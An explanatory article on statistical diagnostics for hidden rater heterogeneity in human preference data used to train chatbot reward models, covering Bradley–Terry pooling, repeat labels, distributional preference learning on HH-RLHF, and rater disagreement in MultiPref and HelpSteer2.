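# Statistical diagnostics for detecting unobserved heterogeneity in human preference data

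## Hidden context and what a comparison can reveal of it

Preference data record people's choices between alternatives, such as two chatbot answers, a petrol car and an electric one, or a gamble and a sure payment. People often have different preferences, but the usual analysis fits a single model to everyone's choices, as if those choices differed only by chance. Statisticians call lasting differences between people's preferences "unobserved heterogeneity" when no recorded variable captures them. Econometricians, psychologists and, more recently, machine-learning researchers have devised tests for it.

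Machine-learning researchers are interested in this problem because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. Developers ask people to compare pairs of responses, fit a reward model that scores each response, and then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes the human input as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous. Noise and heterogeneity call for different remedies but are indistinguishable in many datasets.

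Suppose a thousand raters each compare two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and 500 choose A. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations that fit this count equally well. In the first, every rater finds the responses about equally good and might choose either on a given day. In the second, half the raters firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B. In the third, no rater has a preference to report, because the responses seem tied or impossible to compare, but the form doesn't offer that option, so they click at random. A developer would want to average away the noise in the first case, build separate models for the two groups in the second, and ask a better question in the third, but can't tell from the count which case applies.

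### Comparisons, demonstrations and the Bradley–Terry model

Each record in comparison data contains a prompt or situation, the option the rater chose, and the option the rater rejected. Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt is a question about who is president of South Africa. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that its information might be out of date. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of decisions from which an analyst infers preferences. In chatbot training it is usually a full answer that a person wrote, and in labour economics it could be someone's jobs year by year.

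The standard model for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every item a score s and makes the log-odds of preferring a to b equal to the difference between their scores:

log [ P(a over b) / P(b over a) ] = s(a) − s(b)

Two items with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a score difference of 1 gives the higher-scored item about a 73 percent chance, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). The main alternative, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, uses a normal curve instead of the logistic one and gives very similar fits in practice.

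To fit the scores, an analyst maximises the likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the choices that raters actually made. On the log scale this is a sum over all recorded comparisons:

log L = Σ log σ( s(winner) − s(loser) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, because adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted choice probabilities unchanged. For the evenly split pair, the likelihood is highest when s(A) = s(B), whichever of the three populations cast the votes.

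### Hidden context, and why pooling matters

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the fitted model. The rater's identity is the obvious example, since RLHF datasets usually mix many people's labels anonymously. The term also covers the instructions a rater worked under (one batch of raters may have judged helpfulness and another harmlessness), the day of the week, and passing lapses of attention. Unobserved heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences between raters, is therefore one form of hidden context.

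Unobserved heterogeneity is convenient to describe in terms of rater types, which are groups of raters who share one set of preferences. A pooled model is a single model fitted to all raters' labels as if there were only one type.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people's preferences differ, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled comparisons ranks items by Borda count, given unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly. An item's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other items. This ranking need not match the ranking by average utility, which is how much an item is worth to people on average. They illustrate the difference with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants whose users come mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the grant information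 loses most of its comparisons and gets a low score. Yet the few who need it lose far more by its absence than the rest gain.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example. Nine in ten raters value response 1 at 0.5 and response 2 at 1. The remaining one in ten find response 2 offensive and value it at −10, against 0.5 for response 1. Average utility is 0.5 for response 1 and −0.1 for response 2. Yet if each type votes according to the Bradley–Terry model, response 2 wins about 56 percent of the votes, and the pooled model ranks it higher.

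According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, the two rankings agree when the deviations that hidden context causes are independent and have the same distribution for every item. The grant violates this condition because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about the other items. They also show that the pooled ranking, the Borda order, can differ from the ranking by average utility even when most votes in every pair go to the item with the higher average.

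The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer chose to compare. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, with two equally common types and three responses, raising the third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2 to 4 percent changes which of the other two ranks higher, though nobody's preferences have changed. They also estimated utilities for political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions and found that some change in the sampling would alter the Borda order in 306 of them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the general reason. When no set of scores can reproduce the true choice probabilities, maximum likelihood finds the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data.

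### Why more votes on one pair do not help

Collecting more votes on the same pair would not expose the opposed types if each rater votes only once. Suppose rater i chooses A with probability p_i, and the analyst draws raters at random from a large population and takes one vote from each. The probability that a randomly drawn rater votes for A is p̄, the population average of the p_i. Because a vote has only two possible outcomes, p̄ fully determines its distribution. The number of votes for A among n independent raters therefore follows exactly a binomial distribution with parameters n and p̄, the same distribution that would result if every rater chose A with probability p̄.

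A divided population does not give more erratic counts than a uniform one with the same average preference. The variance of a single vote is always p̄(1 − p̄), which is the sum of the variance within raters, the average of p_i(1 − p_i), and the variance between raters, the variance of the p_i. If every rater tosses a fair coin, the variance within raters is 0.25 and the variance between them is 0. If half always choose A and half always choose B, the variance within raters is 0 and the variance between them is 0.25. In both cases the total is 0.25, and a count from 1,000 raters has a standard deviation of about 16 votes.

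The argument requires independent votes from freshly drawn raters. If one rater votes forty times, or if colleagues copy each other, the counts can vary more than they would under a binomial distribution because the votes are correlated.

Saravanan and colleagues prove this as an impossibility result. If two populations have the same p̄ on every pair in the data, any test that uses only anonymous binary votes will reach the wrong verdict at least half the time in at least one of them. The result also rests on an assumption favourable to binary votes, that people without a preference click each side equally often. If these people tend to click the left response, for example, even the average preference becomes hard to infer.

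### Where evidence can still come from

**Restrictions across pairs.** The Bradley–Terry model can fit any vote share on a single pair, because it has one free score difference to adjust. Ten items form 45 pairs, but the model has only nine free differences, which leaves 36 constraints that the data can violate. Hamilton and colleagues give the simplest form of the constraint, which is that for any three items, the odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. They also explain why the fitted scores can't reveal a violation. Once the set of comparisons is fixed, the scores depend only on each item's total number of wins. Replacing one cycle of results (a beats b, b beats c, c beats a) with its reverse leaves every total unchanged, so a test needs information beyond the totals.

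Pooling votes from different types of rater can break the constraint even if each type obeys it. Suppose half the raters choose a over b 90 percent of the time and b over c 90 percent of the time, which under the model means they choose a over c 98.8 percent of the time. The other half choose at random between any two options. In the pooled votes, a beats b 70 percent of the time and b beats c 70 percent of the time, so under the model a should beat c about 84 percent of the time, but it does so only about 74 percent of the time.

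This evidence can mislead in both directions. A single rater who judges one pair of cars by price and another by comfort can violate the constraint even if there is no second type of rater. Conversely, raters can disagree without violating it. This happens if each rater has a fixed personal score for every item, equal to a common score plus a private deviation drawn from an extreme-value distribution, independently across items and people. Each rater then has a fixed, strict ranking, and few raters need share the same one, yet the pooled votes satisfy the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The same mathematics appears in a derivation that Hamilton and colleagues trace to the 1960s, in which the deviations represented noise in perception. Anonymous comparisons do not distinguish stable disagreement from perceptual noise, so a good fit is weak evidence that raters agree.

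When a dataset links each rater's answers to different pairs, the correlation between those answers can reveal hidden differences between raters. Suppose half the raters like concise responses and choose them nine times in ten, and the other half choose them one time in ten. Each pair splits 50–50, just as it would if every rater tossed a coin each time. With coin tosses, a quarter of the raters would choose the concise response in both of two pairs. With the two types, 41 percent do (half of 0.81 plus half of 0.01). The excess of 16 percentage points is the variance of p_i, the probability that rater i chooses the concise response. That variance cancels out of the single-pair count.

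Shirali and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for reward models. Without information about raters, no estimator that minimises a summed loss, as most practical methods do, can consistently estimate how much reward differences vary between types. They construct a consistent estimator for datasets where labels come in pairs, each pair from the same person. In a demonstration, the decisions are already linked in this way because one person made them all.

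A rater's choices can be correlated for reasons other than taste. A rater who always clicks the left-hand response will seem to prefer concise responses if they are always on the left. Randomizing the placement removes this artefact, but it does not remove a tendency to choose longer text or to read the instructions strictly. Analysts have to decide whether to count such tendencies as preferences.

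A **repeat label** is a second answer by the same rater to the same comparison. Repeat labels separate item ambiguity from persistent disagreement. An item is ambiguous when the pair is close or the prompt is unclear, so the same person might answer differently next time. Persistent disagreement is the part that remains when the same raters answer again. In the concise-response example, a rater's two answers match 82 percent of the time, while answers from two different raters match only half the time. If every rater had been tossing a coin, both figures would be 50 percent. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeat labels identify the amount of persistent disagreement if the second answer is a fresh judgement. Raters who instead remember and repeat their first answer will seem more decided than they are.

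Repeating a comparison with the same rater identifies only the firmly divided population among the three in the opening example. Raters who find A and B nearly equal give matching answers half the time, and so do raters whom the form forced to choose. Only a form with a "no preference" option can separate these two groups.

Asking the same person to repeat a comparison is also relevant to the Borda problem, because several answers begin to show how strong the preference is. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, point out that one vote per person reveals the average probability of winning, but a ranking by average utility needs the average difference in utility. The two can favor different options because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens at its ends.

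### Null hypothesis, size and power

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the analyst rejects only if the data would be surprising were it true. Here the null is usually some version of "all raters have the same preferences". The size of a test is the chance of a false alarm, which means rejecting the null when it is true. Its power is the chance that it rejects the null when heterogeneity exists.

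Suppose 100 raters each answer one evenly split pair twice, and the null hypothesis is that every answer is a fair coin toss. Under the null, about 50 raters should give the same answer both times, and 59 or more should do so in roughly 4 percent of studies, so a test that rejects at 59 or more matches has a size of roughly 4 percent. If there are instead two opposed types of rater who each follow their taste 90 percent of the time, the expected number of matches is 82 and the power is almost 100 percent. The power falls to a little under 50 percent if raters follow their taste 70 percent of the time, and to about 10 percent if they follow it 60 percent of the time. A failure to reject the null may therefore mean only that the types differ mildly.

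With one vote per rater on one pair, coin-tossers and opposed types generate the same distribution of counts, so every test has power equal to its size. A test with a size of 4% is therefore no better at detecting heterogeneity than ignoring the votes and reporting it at random in 4 studies out of 100.

Rejections also need care, because a null hypothesis often combines several claims. For example, the hypothesis that the pooled Bradley–Terry model is correct requires that raters share the same scores, that log-odds follow score differences, and that votes are independent. A rejection means that at least one of these claims is false, but it does not show which.

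### What each kind of dataset permits

The available evidence depends on which records a developer keeps. In the table below, a rater identity can be just a code number that links one person's answers.

| What the dataset holds | What an analyst can test | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One anonymous label per pair | Whether a model's predicted probabilities hold up on average over many pairs | The vote share on any particular pair, and all links between answers |
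| Several raters per pair, no identities | Whether vote shares on connected pairs obey the model's restrictions; which pairs divide raters | Whether a divided pair is ambiguous or splits raters into types |
| Rater identities, many pairs per rater | Whether one rater's answers go together more than chance allows | Whether that rater would give the same answer to the same pair again |
| Repeat labels with identities | How much of the disagreement persists | Why raters differ, and whether they had a preference at all if the form allowed no tie |

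The word "connected" in the second row matters because the restrictions constrain the data only when the same items are compared in several combinations, as when raters compare a with b, b with c, and a with c. Datasets about cars or universities can include such comparisons. A chatbot dataset with two new responses for every prompt has none, so an analyst can test the restrictions there only by assuming that scores depend on features that different responses share.

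Large preference datasets often have few votes per person, even when they record who cast each vote. Aiyer and Shao cite the January 2024 data from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models and vote for the one they prefer. The data contain 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and a user's votes are not necessarily on the same kind of task.

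Recording response times might make up for some of this. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) model each rater as accumulating evidence until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences produce fast answers. If votes split 50–50, fast answers suggest groups with opposed preferences, while slow answers suggest indifference. They prove that choices and response times together recover the population's average preference, even when raters are anonymous and each answers only once. The proof requires all raters to share the same threshold, but hasty and careful people may have different ones. They also note that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet log response times.

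## The HH-RLHF dataset: distributional preference learning

HH-RLHF is a public dataset from Anthropic. Each record contains a conversation between a person and an AI assistant, two candidates for the assistant's next reply, and a label for the preferred reply. Raters judged some of the comparisons by which reply was more helpful and honest, and the rest by which was less harmful. The two criteria often conflict, since refusing a dangerous request is harmless but unhelpful. Siththaranjan and colleagues pooled the comparisons and withheld the criterion from the reward model. Because they knew which criterion applied to each comparison, they could check whether a method detects this hidden context.

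The original labels were unsuitable for this. Most prompts in the helpfulness part are innocuous requests, while most in the harmlessness part are attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Reward models trained on both parts could recognise the kind of prompt and apply the matching criterion, so the criterion was hardly hidden. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore created part of the hidden context themselves, by picking half of the dataset at random and having GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, relabel it by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human rater, the two agreed 63 percent of the time, which is similar to the agreement between Anthropic's own researchers and its raters.

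### Two ways to predict a distribution of scores

Distributional preference learning (DPL) trains a reward model to output a distribution of scores for each response instead of one score. A wide distribution should indicate that the response's value depends on something the model does not receive as input. DPL has two versions, both made by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, with a new final layer.

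The mean-and-variance version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response and treats the score as normally distributed. If a rater preferred a to b, the loss for that comparison is

−log Φ( [μ(a) − μ(b)] / √[σ(a)² + σ(b)²] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a score drawn for a exceeds a score drawn for b. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, this probability is 76 percent. Raising a's standard deviation to 3 lowers it to 62 percent.

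The categorical version drops the normal curve. It outputs ten probabilities for each response, one for each of ten evenly spaced scores u₁, …, u₁₀ between 0 and 1. Its loss is

−log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | a) p(uⱼ | b) w(i, j)

where w(i, j) is 1 if uᵢ is larger than uⱼ, 0 if it is smaller, and ½ if they are equal. A response that gets half its probability at the top of the scale and half at the bottom has an even chance against a response that sits firmly in the middle.

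A synthetic experiment shows how training can produce a wide distribution. The alternatives are numbers between 0 and 1, and the hidden context is a fair coin toss. An alternative *a* below 0.8 is always worth *a*. From 0.8 upwards, it is worth either 2*a* or nothing, depending on the coin. Its average worth is still *a*, so these alternatives are the best on average. Yet they win only about half of their comparisons, with Borda counts between 0.45 and 0.55, while an alternative just below 0.8 has a Borda count of almost 0.9.

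Ordinary preference learning reproduced the Borda order, as the theory predicts. DPL was able to give the alternatives above 0.8 wide distributions because an alternative such as 0.9 wins about half its comparisons with weak and strong alternatives alike. A wide distribution can produce that pattern, but a single middling score can't, since it would imply beating the weak alternatives and losing to the strong ones. The setting favours DPL because every alternative is compared with many others and neighbouring numbers behave alike.

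### The r² values in HH-RLHF

To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt the coefficient of determination from regression:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / ( Var[μ(a)] + E[σ(a)²] )

The numerator of r² is the variance of the mean scores across alternatives. The denominator is that variance plus the average variance within each alternative's score distribution. "Distributional Preference Learning" interprets 1 − r² as the share of variation in utility that hidden context causes. In the synthetic example, the variance of the means is 0.083 and the average variance within alternatives is 0.163, so the true r² is about 0.34.

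They trained both versions on the helpfulness comparisons, on the harmlessness comparisons, and on the two combined.

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmless | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions give the lowest value for the combined data, as the researchers expected. The size of the drop is also plausible. Pooling would halve r² if the two criteria were unrelated but equally variable, with the same amount of noise, and would leave it unchanged if they were identical. The mean-and-variance figure falls from an average of 0.83 to 0.53, about 64 percent of that average, which would fit two criteria that overlap somewhat.

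In a second experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether the learned spread is useful for individual responses. They took 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers ("jailbreaks"), each with one safe and one harmful response, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful response higher. An ordinary model did so for 52.4 percent of prompts when trained on the helpfulness data, 3.7 percent when trained on the harmlessness data and 25.1 percent when trained on both. The DPL models trained on both did slightly worse when responses were ranked by mean score, at 30.5 percent (mean-and-variance) and 32.1 percent (categorical). Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of their score distributions, which penalises spread, lowered these rates to 20.3 and 13.4 percent respectively, with little or no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This suggests that the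 learned spread carries some information about responses where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. However, the mean-and-variance model improved on the ordinary model trained on both datasets by only nine prompts out of 187, and the experiment did not test a chatbot trained on these scores.

### What else can lower r²

Siththaranjan and colleagues do not give a null distribution for r², so there is no threshold below which a value would count as evidence of hidden context. Tests based on the curvature of choice probabilities, which econometricians have applied to vehicle choices in California, do have such a threshold. The lack of one matters because the same value in the table, 0.53, is the combined result for the mean-and-variance version and the harmless-only result for the categorical version. The two single-criterion datasets also differ from each other, by 0.12 in the mean-and-variance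 version and 0.10 in the categorical version. The categorical difference is almost as large as that version's fall of 0.12 from the harmless data to the combined data.

Random noise lowers r² even if all raters are identical. Suppose all raters share the same scores, which have a variance of 1 across responses, and each judgement adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to each score. Then r² is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, even though the raters do not differ. This is a false alarm for a developer who wants to know whether different people need different models. Siththaranjan and colleagues would not call it one, because their definition of hidden context includes momentary noise.

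In this example σ is the same for every response, so the mean-and-variance model reduces to the Thurstone–Mosteller model. r² then measures only how large the score differences are relative to the noise. Evidence against a single-score model would have to come from differences in σ between responses, which r² averages away.

A reward model's limitations can have the same effect. Suppose raters check arithmetic with a calculator and always prefer the correct answer. If the network can't distinguish correct sums from incorrect ones, it can't predict the labels and will fit wide distributions. The answers are part of the input, so nothing is hidden in the sense of the definition. A more capable network trained on the same labels would have a higher r².

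For the categorical version, r² also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The loss uses only the order of the ten scores, so moving the top score from 1 to 10 would change r² without changing any predicted choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also stabilised the training with a small bonus for spread-out probabilities, which tends to increase the variance within each response and so lower r². The categorical values are therefore not comparable with the mean-and-variance values, and neither set is a direct estimate of the amount of hidden context.

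### One rater judges both responses

Both losses treat the two responses' scores as independent draws. But the same rater judges both responses by the same criterion, so whatever raises or lowers one score may do the same to the other.

Suppose two answers explain how to pick a lock, and the first is slightly better written. They score 5.5 and 5 on helpfulness, and −4.5 and −5 on harmlessness. Raters using either criterion prefer the first answer, so the vote is unanimous, even though each answer's score differs by 10 points between the criteria. If DPL had learned exactly these two distributions, it would predict that the first answer wins only 75 percent of the time, because one of the four equally likely combinations pairs the first answer's harmlessness score with the second answer's helpfulness score. Training would move the model away from the correct distributions and towards narrow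 ones that fit the unanimous vote. DPL therefore can't detect hidden context that affects both responses in the same way, because such context doesn't change which response raters choose.

A mixture model avoids the mismatch by letting the same type judge both responses. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, fit several Bradley–Terry models at once and let the share of each depend on the prompt:

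P(a over b | prompt) = Σₖ wₖ(prompt) · σ( rₖ(a) − rₖ(b) )

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry likelihood, rₖ is the reward function of type k, and wₖ is that type's share. In the lock-picking example, both types would prefer the first answer and the model would predict a near-unanimous vote.

However, this model does not test whether types exist, because the analyst sets their number in advance and the training loss includes a term that pushes their shares towards equality. If the fitted model has several types with substantial shares, that is partly a result of the method. When each pair has only one anonymous label, the data also provide little guidance on how to divide a population into types, for the same reasons that a single vote share provides little.

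### Variation between prompts

The r² formula has a further problem in chatbot data, where raters compare only responses to the same prompt. These comparisons determine only the differences between a prompt's scores, so adding a constant to all of them would fit the data equally well. The network's architecture and training determine that constant more or less by accident.

These constants still affect r². Suppose that mean scores have a variance of 1 among responses to the same prompt and that the average σ² is also 1, so r² is 0.5. Adding a constant to each prompt's scores, with a variance of 8 across prompts, raises the variance of the means to 9 and r² to 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, but doesn't change the fit to the data.

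Siththaranjan and colleagues define the variance over all alternatives, and in their HH-RLHF experiment an alternative is a prompt together with a response. They don't mention subtracting each prompt's average first, either in the definition or in the appendix on training. As published, the measure therefore includes variation between prompts. This problem does not arise in their synthetic experiment, where any two alternatives can be compared.

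A rough calculation suggests that the difference could be large. If an r² of 0.89 held among responses to the same prompt, and scores were roughly normal, the mean scores would predict a rater's choice about 89 percent of the time. The ordinary reward model trained on the helpfulness data predicted only 72.6 percent of the human choices in the helpfulness test set, which corresponds to an r² of about 0.42 under the same assumptions. Some of the gap may have another cause, such as overconfidence in the DPL model. The published results do not include that model's accuracy after training on the helpfulness data alone. But the r² of 0.89 can hardly mean that hidden context accounts for only 11 percent of raters' disagreement over two replies.

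An analyst can remove the per-prompt constants by subtracting each prompt's average score, or by computing r² from score differences within pairs, where the constants cancel.

### What determines the variance of a response seen once

In HH-RLHF, each prompt comes with two responses, and a typical response appears in only one comparison. Even if a thousand raters judged that pair, their votes would give only one vote share, while the mean-and-variance model needs a mean and a standard deviation for each response. A mean difference of 1 with a combined variance of 1 predicts the same 84 percent share as a mean difference of 2 with a combined variance of 4. The vote share also doesn't show which response has the larger variance.

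More responses to the same prompt would help test the model. If K responses are all compared with each other, there are K(K − 1)/2 vote shares. The model has 2K − 2 free parameters, because shifting all the means equally, or rescaling the means and standard deviations together, does not change the predicted shares. Three responses give three shares for four parameters, and four give six for six. At least five responses, which give ten shares for eight parameters, are needed to leave constraints that could show the model to be wrong.

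With two responses per prompt, the network has to estimate a reply's variance by extrapolating from replies to other prompts that it represents similarly. For example, if replies that comply with dangerous requests win some comparisons by a wide margin and lose others just as clearly, the network can assign a large variance to replies of that kind. The jailbreak results suggest that this sometimes works well. But the estimate depends on which replies the network represents as similar, and if it is wrong, the labels for that reply alone could not correct it.

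*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han et al., 2026) examines this weakness in mean-and-variance reward models. It proves that preference data do not identify the means and standard deviations, since adding a constant to all means, or multiplying means and standard deviations by the same positive number, leaves every choice probability unchanged. Neither operation affects r², which is a ratio of variances. The prompt-specific constants do distort it, but the proof does not cover them because it considers a single constant for all prompts.

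In more directly relevant experiments, they trained reward models on datasets in which several raters or AI judges had compared each pair of responses, using the share of votes as the label. The mean-and-variance model performed about as well as Bradley–Terry. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, it scored 73.2 percent to Bradley–Terry's 71.7 after training on one dataset, and 78.7 to 79.4 after training on another. Its means and standard deviations were also strongly correlated. If the standard deviation can largely be predicted from the mean, it adds little information about which responses divide people.

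They solve this by also asking whether each response's quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84 percent of judgements put a response above 0 and 50 percent put it above 1, its quality has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If only 69 percent put it above 0 and 50 percent put it above 1, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. Two such "anchors" are enough to identify the mean and standard deviation, and they also fix the constant for each prompt.

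With anchors, the correlation between mean and spread weakened and accuracy on RewardBench rose, for example from 73.2 percent to between 78.4 and 82.1 percent on the first dataset. However, Fang and colleagues computed the anchor labels from the scores of another reward model or an AI judge, not from people's answers. The higher accuracy may therefore come from information in these stronger models' scores, and the recovered spread may describe how unpredictable those scores are. Measuring disagreement between people would require asking people the threshold questions.

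### What the contrast between datasets supports

Most of these objections concern the level of r². Comparing datasets is more robust, because a bias that affects all of them equally does not explain why one has a lower value. The drop in r² on the combined data is therefore better evidence than the value of 0.53 itself. It supports the claim that, under similar training, DPL estimates more spread when labels follow two criteria that cannot be identified from the prompt.

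With the original labels, however, prompts would have badly confounded the comparison, since the helpfulness and harmlessness parts contain different kinds of request. Relabelling half of the data meant that the prompt no longer indicated the criterion, but it also made the labeller change with the criterion. In the helpfulness part, people gave the helpfulness labels and GPT-3.5 gave the harmlessness labels. In the harmlessness part, it was the other way round. Any systematic difference between people's and GPT-3.5's judgements would therefore lower r² even if the two criteria were the same.

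The paper does not specify whether the single-criterion datasets include the relabelled comparisons. If they do, readers can tell from the kind of prompt whether a person or GPT-3.5 supplied the label, which they cannot do in the combined data. If the datasets contain only the original labels, their prompts differ, so the free constants could vary more in one dataset than in another.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also made two training passes over each single-criterion dataset but only one over the combined data, so that all models received about the same number of updates. Training on a comparison a second time can make a network more confident about it, which would raise r² in the single-criterion datasets for reasons unrelated to hidden context.

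A control could address most of these points. An analyst would randomly split the combined data into two halves and train on each half twice. If the halves sorted by criterion had a clearly higher r² than many random halves, neither the amount of data nor the repetition could explain the difference. The prompts could not explain it either if both criteria cover the same mix of prompts. Separating the effect of the criterion from that of the labeller would require either people or GPT-3.5 to label all the comparisons by both criteria.

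This control requires the analyst to know the criterion in order to sort by it, which limits the method. A developer who suspects an unrecorded difference between raters has only a single value of r², with no sorted halves to compare it with. The developer could get a reference point by simulation: fit an ordinary single-score model, generate artificial labels from it for the same pairs, train DPL on those labels, and repeat this many times to see what values of r² arise when the only hidden context is the noise in that model. Each repetition requires fine-tuning a language model again. An unusually low r² for the real labels would show that the single-score model is wrong, but not that raters have lasting differences.

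Formal inference is easier when the relevant information about raters is recorded. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that all raters share one reward function but follow it with different reliability. They multiply the difference in reward between two responses by a factor that depends on recorded characteristics such as age or gender. A factor of 1 for everyone gives the Bradley–Terry model, a larger factor means more consistent choices, and a negative factor means that the rater tends to choose the worse response. They derive the large-sample distribution of their estimates and use it to construct confidence intervals for the reward difference. These intervals measure uncertainty due to limited data, which DPL's σ is not meant to capture. The model needs an identifying assumption that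 fixes part of the factor in advance, so that the factor can be separated from the rewards. It also cannot represent raters who agree about some things and have opposite tastes in others.

Later work has also used DPL as a baseline for prediction. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, by Poddar, Wan and colleagues, presents a method that infers a hidden variable for each user. The code released with the paper includes both DPL versions and directs users to their accuracy. High accuracy would not validate the learned spread, because models with very different variances can predict the same choices.

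Repeat labels would be a better check. Saravanan and colleagues code answers as +1 and −1 and measure persistent disagreement on a pair as the variance, across raters, of each rater's average answer. They show that half this variance equals the rate at which two raters disagree minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier answer. A developer could collect repeat labels for a few hundred comparisons, some with responses to which DPL assigns a large variance and some without. If DPL has found lasting differences between people, the difference between the two rates should be large for the high-variance pairs and small for the others.

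## MultiPref and HelpSteer2: ambiguous items or different kinds of rater

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are preference datasets in which several people judged every pair of chatbot responses, so they show whether raters agreed. HH-RLHF can't show this because it has one label per comparison. The creators of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 had published only aggregated labels until Zhang, Wang and colleagues released and analysed the individual ones in *Diverging Preferences* (2025). They conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual tastes rather than mistakes. Such differences in taste would be unobserved heterogeneity, but the disagreements could also come from ambiguous items, which the same person might judge differently next time.

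### How often raters disagree

MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two experts. *ResponseRank* (2025) defines the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Raters choose a response or declare a tie, and mark a preference as significant or slight. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Its raters score each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5 rather than comparing the responses directly. Zhang and colleagues treat a one-point difference in scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as significant.

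They call a pair "diverging" if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every rater reported only a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 diverge. These include the 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs in which each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

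The share of diverging pairs depends on how many raters judge each pair. Suppose there are no rater types, and every rater has the same 10 percent chance of choosing the less popular response. At least one rater will dissent on 27 percent of pairs with three raters, 34 percent with four and 41 percent with five. Shares of this size can therefore arise from noise alone.

Zhang and colleagues also report the quadratic-weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large differences more heavily:

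κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two raters' answers on the same pair) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so the squared differences between raters were 73 and 61 percent of those expected by chance. Both noisy raters and raters with firm but opposed tastes lower kappa.

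Cleaning can remove disagreement from a dataset before its release, and a test for heterogeneity would then mostly reflect the filtering. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues restored. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) lists a weighted kappa of 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, a related dataset of direct comparisons, and attributes similarly high values in its own data partly to the removal of outlying labels and high-disagreement samples.

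### Causes that readers find in the text

To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed a list of ten causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
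| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response uses 356 words to list factors to consider, while the other explains in 53 words that the choice depends on the recipient. Three of the researchers independently labelled 50 further pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well, with an unweighted kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

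This agreement shows that readers can apply the categories fairly consistently, but not that the categories explain the votes. The readers inferred the causes from the responses, and the raters might have given other reasons. The readers also looked only at diverging pairs. Chatbot responses often differ in length, so differences in verbosity might be just as common in pairs on which all raters agreed. A better test would mix diverging and unanimous pairs, hide the votes, and check whether readers find a difference in verbosity more often in the diverging ones.

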